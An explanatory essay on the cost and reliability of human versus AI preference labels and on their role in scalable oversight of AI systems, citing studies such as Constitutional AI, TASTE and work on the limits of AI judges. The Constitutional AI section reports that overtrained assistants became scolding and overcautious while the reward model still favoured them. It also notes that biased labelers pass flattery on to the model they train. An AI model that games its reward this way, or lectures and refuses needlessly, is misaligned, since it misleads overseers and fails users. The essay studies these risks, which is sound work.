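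The study is good evidence that a team with a few hundred dollars and a small model should start with AI data, but much weaker evidence that human labels are worse for summaries.

"Human data" also varies widely in quality. One of the helpfulness datasets contains preferences inferred from Reddit scores, and training on it made all three models worse. Banerjee and colleagues assigned this data a cost of $1.30 per pair too, although no one was paid to label it.

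### Why companies still buy human labels

Large AI companies spend far more on human labels than any of these experiments did. Lambert's chapter *Preference Data* puts a smaller contract at about $500,000. At his prices of $1 to $10 per label, that buys between 50,000 and 500,000 labels. The same number of AI labels at a cent each would cost between $500 and $5,000.

The price per usable label is higher than the contract price because buyers throw out much of the first batches, according to Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*. If a team discards a quarter of its labels, each remaining one costs a third more. Suppliers can also be hard to find because labeling companies have a limited workforce and favor customers with large budgets or famous names. Buyers must book work on mathematics or coding weeks ahead. Lambert thinks companies probably spend millions of dollars on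 labels that never contribute to a finished model.

Difficult material raises both the wage and the time per rating. A specialist earning $60 an hour who needs ten minutes to compare two answers costs $10 per label before overhead, which is near the upper end of Lambert's range.

Labels also go out of date. They work best when the responses being compared come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a company can't buy one large dataset and keep using it. Meta, for example, collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. AI labels go out of date too, but they are quicker to replace.

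Lambert reports that leading companies still regard human preference data as a major competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that AI labels perform comparably. One possible reason is that human labels give finer control over a model's personality or its behavior in a real product, but he notes that researchers haven't studied this. The companies publish little about their labeling, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the human data is worth the money or whether they buy it partly out of habit.

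Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness results offer one plausible explanation. Their AI data stopped improving models after a few hundred dollars of spending, while the best human data was still improving them at $13,000. A small research group may never spend enough to make human labels worthwhile, but a company spending $500,000 is spending far more than enough, if the pattern holds for larger models.

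Companies can combine human and AI labels. Nvidia has trained models on both feedback from language models and human preference data from the labeling company Scale AI. Lambert also describes research in which people label the difficult examples and a model labels the rest, which keeps the human share small. He recommends that newcomers try AI feedback first, and expects larger projects to add human labels eventually.

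Companies also pay for human preferences to evaluate models they have already trained. Arena runs a public site where people compare answers from different models. According to Lambert, it was on course for about $100 million a year in revenue within roughly eight months of starting to sell such comparisons to businesses.

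## What cheap labels change in the supervision of AI, and what they do not

Most labels priced so far are for short texts that an ordinary reader can judge in a minute or two. AI systems now also write large programs, research plans and long proofs, and people often need hours to tell which of two such outputs is better. Scalable oversight is the name for methods of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check unaided. One of the simplest is to have an AI labeler compare the outputs. Low prices make this practical on a large scale, but they don't ensure that the labels are correct.

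### Anthropic's argument and its conditions

Bai and colleagues presented Constitutional AI in 2022 partly as a step toward "scaling supervision", their phrase for techniques in which AI helps people supervise other AI, so that a smaller amount of better human input is enough. Their short list of principles is also easier to inspect than tens of thousands of preference labels, because nobody can work out the combined effect of that many labels. They say they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way, and they wanted a wider group of people to redevelop them.

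They thought the approach might also work for AI systems that outperform people, but only if the supervisor's ability keeps pace with that of the model it supervises and the supervisor stays aligned with the goals people intended.

Cheap AI labels help make a model more capable only while a stronger model exists to do the labeling. The developer of the best model has none, so it has to hope that judging a response is easier than writing one.

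Cheaper labels do not improve alignment, because a labeler that favors flattering answers passes that bias on to the model trained on its labels, whatever the labels cost. Bai and colleagues warned that automating supervision could obscure how decisions are made, which is one reason they had their labeler write out its reasoning.

Their own experiment produced a mild failure of this kind. Assistants they trained for too long became overly harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or put stock reassurances into most of their answers. The reward model scored these responses highly, although nobody wanted them. The researchers could notice the problem because scolding and stock phrases are obvious in a chat reply. A long research plan with a flaw in it could score just as highly, and the flaw could be much harder to spot.

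### More labels don't correct a shared mistake

If AI labels are so cheap, a team could buy several for each pair and take the majority. This works well when the labelers make different mistakes. Suppose that each of five labelers picks the response people prefer 78 percent of the time, as Google's best labeler did on summaries. If their mistakes are independent, at least three of the five are right on about 93 percent of pairs:

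0.78⁵ + 5 × 0.78⁴ × 0.22 + 10 × 0.78³ × 0.22² ≈ 0.93

If all five labelers go wrong on the same pairs, the majority is right 78 percent of the time, and the team has paid five times as much for the same labels. Real labelers' mistakes overlap only partly. Suppose that all labelers get the same 12 percent of pairs wrong and that their other mistakes are independent. A majority of five is then right on 87 percent of pairs, and adding more labelers cannot raise that above 88 percent.

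Lee and colleagues tried a simple version of this by sampling 16 explanations from the same model for each pair and averaging the resulting verdicts. Agreement with people fell from 78.0 percent to between 72.8 and 76.2 percent, with larger drops when they allowed more randomness in the sampling. If the mistakes had been independent, agreement would have risen to about 99 percent. The randomness probably made the individual explanations worse, so the drop doesn't mean that averaging is harmful in itself, and Bai and colleagues had seen a small gain from averaging five samples. But if the mistakes had been mostly independent, averaging 16 verdicts would have more than made up for slightly worse explanations.

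Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies showing that different language models often make highly correlated errors.

### Harder judgments

An AI labeler's agreement with people also depends on how different the two responses are. In *VA-Judger*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) needed labels for short AI-generated videos with sound. The easy pairs came from two video models, one clearly better than the other, and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 80 percent of 200 such pairs. The hard pairs came from a single model run twice on the same prompt with different random seeds, and agreement fell to 60 percent on 200 of those. The researchers used Gemini's judgments for the 4,390 easy pairs and had people label all 9,146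 hard ones.

Training a language model mostly involves hard pairs, because both responses usually come from the policy itself or a closely related model. A labeler tested on pairs from two unequal models will therefore look better than it performs in training. Still, Gemini's 60 percent on the hard clips doesn't prove that it judges them poorly, since two people might often disagree about them too.

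Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, made that comparison for an expert task, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first they agreed on only 53 percent of pairs, hardly better than guessing. They then discussed their disagreements in twos and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the label on these 77 percent of the time. A more common measure of agreement gives 83 percent but covers only 50 of the pairs.

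The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60 percent of the labels. None of the others did clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is harder to attribute to the small sample.

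Part of the gap comes from a mistake the models shared. Opus had written each proposal in answer to a question, and the models focused on how well the proposal answered it, although the scoring guide told judges not to. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. A majority vote among the models would probably have kept the mistake. Changing the prompt reduced it, but the researchers needed expert labels to find it.

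In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote relatively little and had no web search. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48 to 60 percent as it reasoned for longer. None of the other four models in that experiment improved at both comparing proposals and scoring them one at a time.

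The human labels were expensive, even at ten minutes per proposal. Four researchers rated each group of five questions, and each spent 90 minutes scoring and 60 minutes discussing, which comes to 90 hours for 45 questions. At the $60 an hour used earlier for a specialist, that is $5,400, or about $59 for each of the 92 labels. Fable 5 judged each pair four times, with and without the question and in both orders. If it wrote 5,000 tokens each time, the output would cost about 80 cents at the price of Claude Fable 5.2. On these figures, a human label costs over 70 times as much as an AI label. That ratio is much higher than in Google's estimate, but the AI labels here were only slightly better than chance.

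Models can do much better at research judgment when an experiment supplies the answer. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight AI research problems while a separate coding agent ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score, although the margin of error is wide (between 1.15 and 4.37 times less). It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run. A developer who can measure results like this doesn't need preference labels. Safety proposals are harder to judge because many concern the risks of future systems, and no experiment today can settle which of those proposals is better.

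### When the experts disagree

Low agreement between AI and human labels can also come from problems with the human labels. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. Although the psychiatrists shared a detailed rubric, their inter-rater reliability was between 0.087 and 0.295, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is usually the minimum acceptable. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad response could do the most damage.

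In interviews, the psychiatrists described coherent approaches that put safety, keeping the person engaged or cultural context first, and these led them to different ratings. Some of their disagreement would disappear if they compared pairs of responses instead of scoring each one, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still agree on which response is better. Disagreement that comes from different priorities would remain. An AI labeler could agree with one psychiatrist and disagree with another, and averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings could produce a standard that none of them holds.

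The developer has to choose which approach an assistant should follow, and hiring more psychiatrists wouldn't settle that choice. Bai and colleagues' case for written principles seems strongest here, because an AI labeler can apply one stated approach to every pair of responses, and outsiders can see which approach the developer picked.

### What it costs to check AI labels

A team that buys AI labels can have people label some of the same pairs and measure how often the two sets of labels agree. A random sample of 385 pairs, chosen in advance, is enough to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. But people often look at the results as they come in and stop when the answer seems clear, and the usual calculation then understates the uncertainty.

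Gao and colleagues' method produces a range that stays valid whenever the team stops. When choosing pairs for human review, it favors those where the human label is hardest to predict from the AI verdicts. To correct for this selection, it gives more weight to pairs that were unlikely to be chosen, so a pair with a one-in-five chance of human review counts five times. On votes from Chatbot Arena, now known as Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels on average to produce a range 10 points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100.

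| Price of a human label | 385 labels, number fixed in advance | 870 labels, free to stop at any time |
|---|---|---|
| $0.67 (Google's estimate) | $258 | $583 |
| $1.30 (Banerjee and colleagues) | $501 | $1,131 |
| $10 (specialist, ten minutes) | $3,850 | $8,700 |
| $59 (researchers, as in *TASTE*) | about $23,000 | about $51,000 |

A human audit of AI labels is affordable for ordinary text, but it makes up more of the total cost as the labels get cheaper. AI labels for all 92,000 pairs in the summary dataset would have cost about $5,200 at GPT-4's 2023 price, so a $583 audit would have added 11 percent. At GPT-6 Luna's price, the same labels would cost about $21, and the audit would cost almost 28 times as much as the labels.

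A range of 10 points is also fairly coarse, and halving it takes about four times as many labels. One overall rate can hide a serious weakness, as Fable 5's 60 percent did, so a team needs a separate sample for each kind of pair on which it wants to check its labeler. The audit has a deeper problem for work that people can't judge well, because it measures agreement with people who may be wrong.

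### How many human labels an AI judge can save

Evaluating finished models is even more demanding, because competing models often differ by only a few points. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that an AI judge with an agreement rate of *r* can misstate a model's score by up to 1 − *r* in either direction. In the worst case, the judge reliably ranks two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*), which is 44 points at 78 percent agreement. The judge would need agreement above 99 percent to separate two models that are 2 points apart.

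Those are worst cases, but a judge weaker than the models it grades can come close to them. Whenever the judge has the wrong answer to a question, it marks a model down for being right. On yes-or-no questions, if every model is right wherever the judge is right, the judge ranks the models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4, which scored 84 percent on a broad multiple-choice test, to grade Claude Sonnet and several hypothetical versions made by correcting some of Sonnet's wrong answers. GPT-4's grades badly distorted the ranking.

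*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, a 2026 paper, notes that most evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or rely on fixes such as repeated prompting. A more reliable approach is to estimate the judge's bias from a small set of human labels. Suppose an AI judge prefers a model's answers in 70 percent of 10,000 comparisons. People also label 500 comparisons. In those, the judge prefers the model's answers 71 percent of the time and the people 64 percent. Subtracting the 7-point difference from 70 gives a corrected win rate of 63 percent.

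The correction removes the bias on average, but it is only as precise as the 500 human labels allow. Dorner and colleagues worked out how much a method of this kind can save at best. Even with unlimited free AI verdicts, the limit is

share of human labels saved = ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They then proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. The AI judge can therefore save at most half of the human labels.

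Suppose a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly and the judge answers 85 percent correctly, that their mistakes are unrelated, and that they never give the same wrong answer. The judge marks the model wrong on 23.5 percent of questions, but on more than half of those the model is right and the judge is wrong. Here ρ² is about 0.36, so a team that would have needed 1,000 human labels without the judge still needs about 640.

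In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, savings of more than half were rare and appeared only when a leading model judged much weaker ones. A company evaluating its best new model might therefore cut the cost by no more than half, even with a judge that costs a hundredth as much as a person. The limit doesn't apply to training, where imperfect labels can still produce a good policy, as Lee and colleagues found. It also depends on people labeling a random sample, so a company could save more by choosing the comparisons more cleverly.

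### Sending only some pairs to people

Huang and colleagues divided the labeling by difficulty and also used Gemini on the hard pairs. People chose the better clip and named the qualities that decided it, such as sound or picture. Gemini then wrote detailed comparisons, and the researchers kept those that agreed with the person's choice and scored the chosen clip higher on every quality the person had named. That left 4,436 comparisons to train on.

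Huang and colleagues knew which pairs were hard because they had built them that way. A team with ordinary data has to guess, and the AI labeler's confidence is an unreliable guide because a labeler with a consistent bias can be confident and wrong. Gao and colleagues' method learns from the human labels as they arrive and gives every pair at least a small chance of human review. Without that chance, a person might never see a mistake that all the AI labelers made confidently.

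People can also give different kinds of answer at different prices. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) considers a case in which two AI models each estimate something, such as how polite a request is. Asking a person which estimate is closer to the true value is cheap, and asking them to work out that value costs more. The paper shows that comparisons are worth buying only if they add enough information for their price. Some true values are always necessary, because without them the final estimate can stay wrong no matter how many comparisons the team buys.
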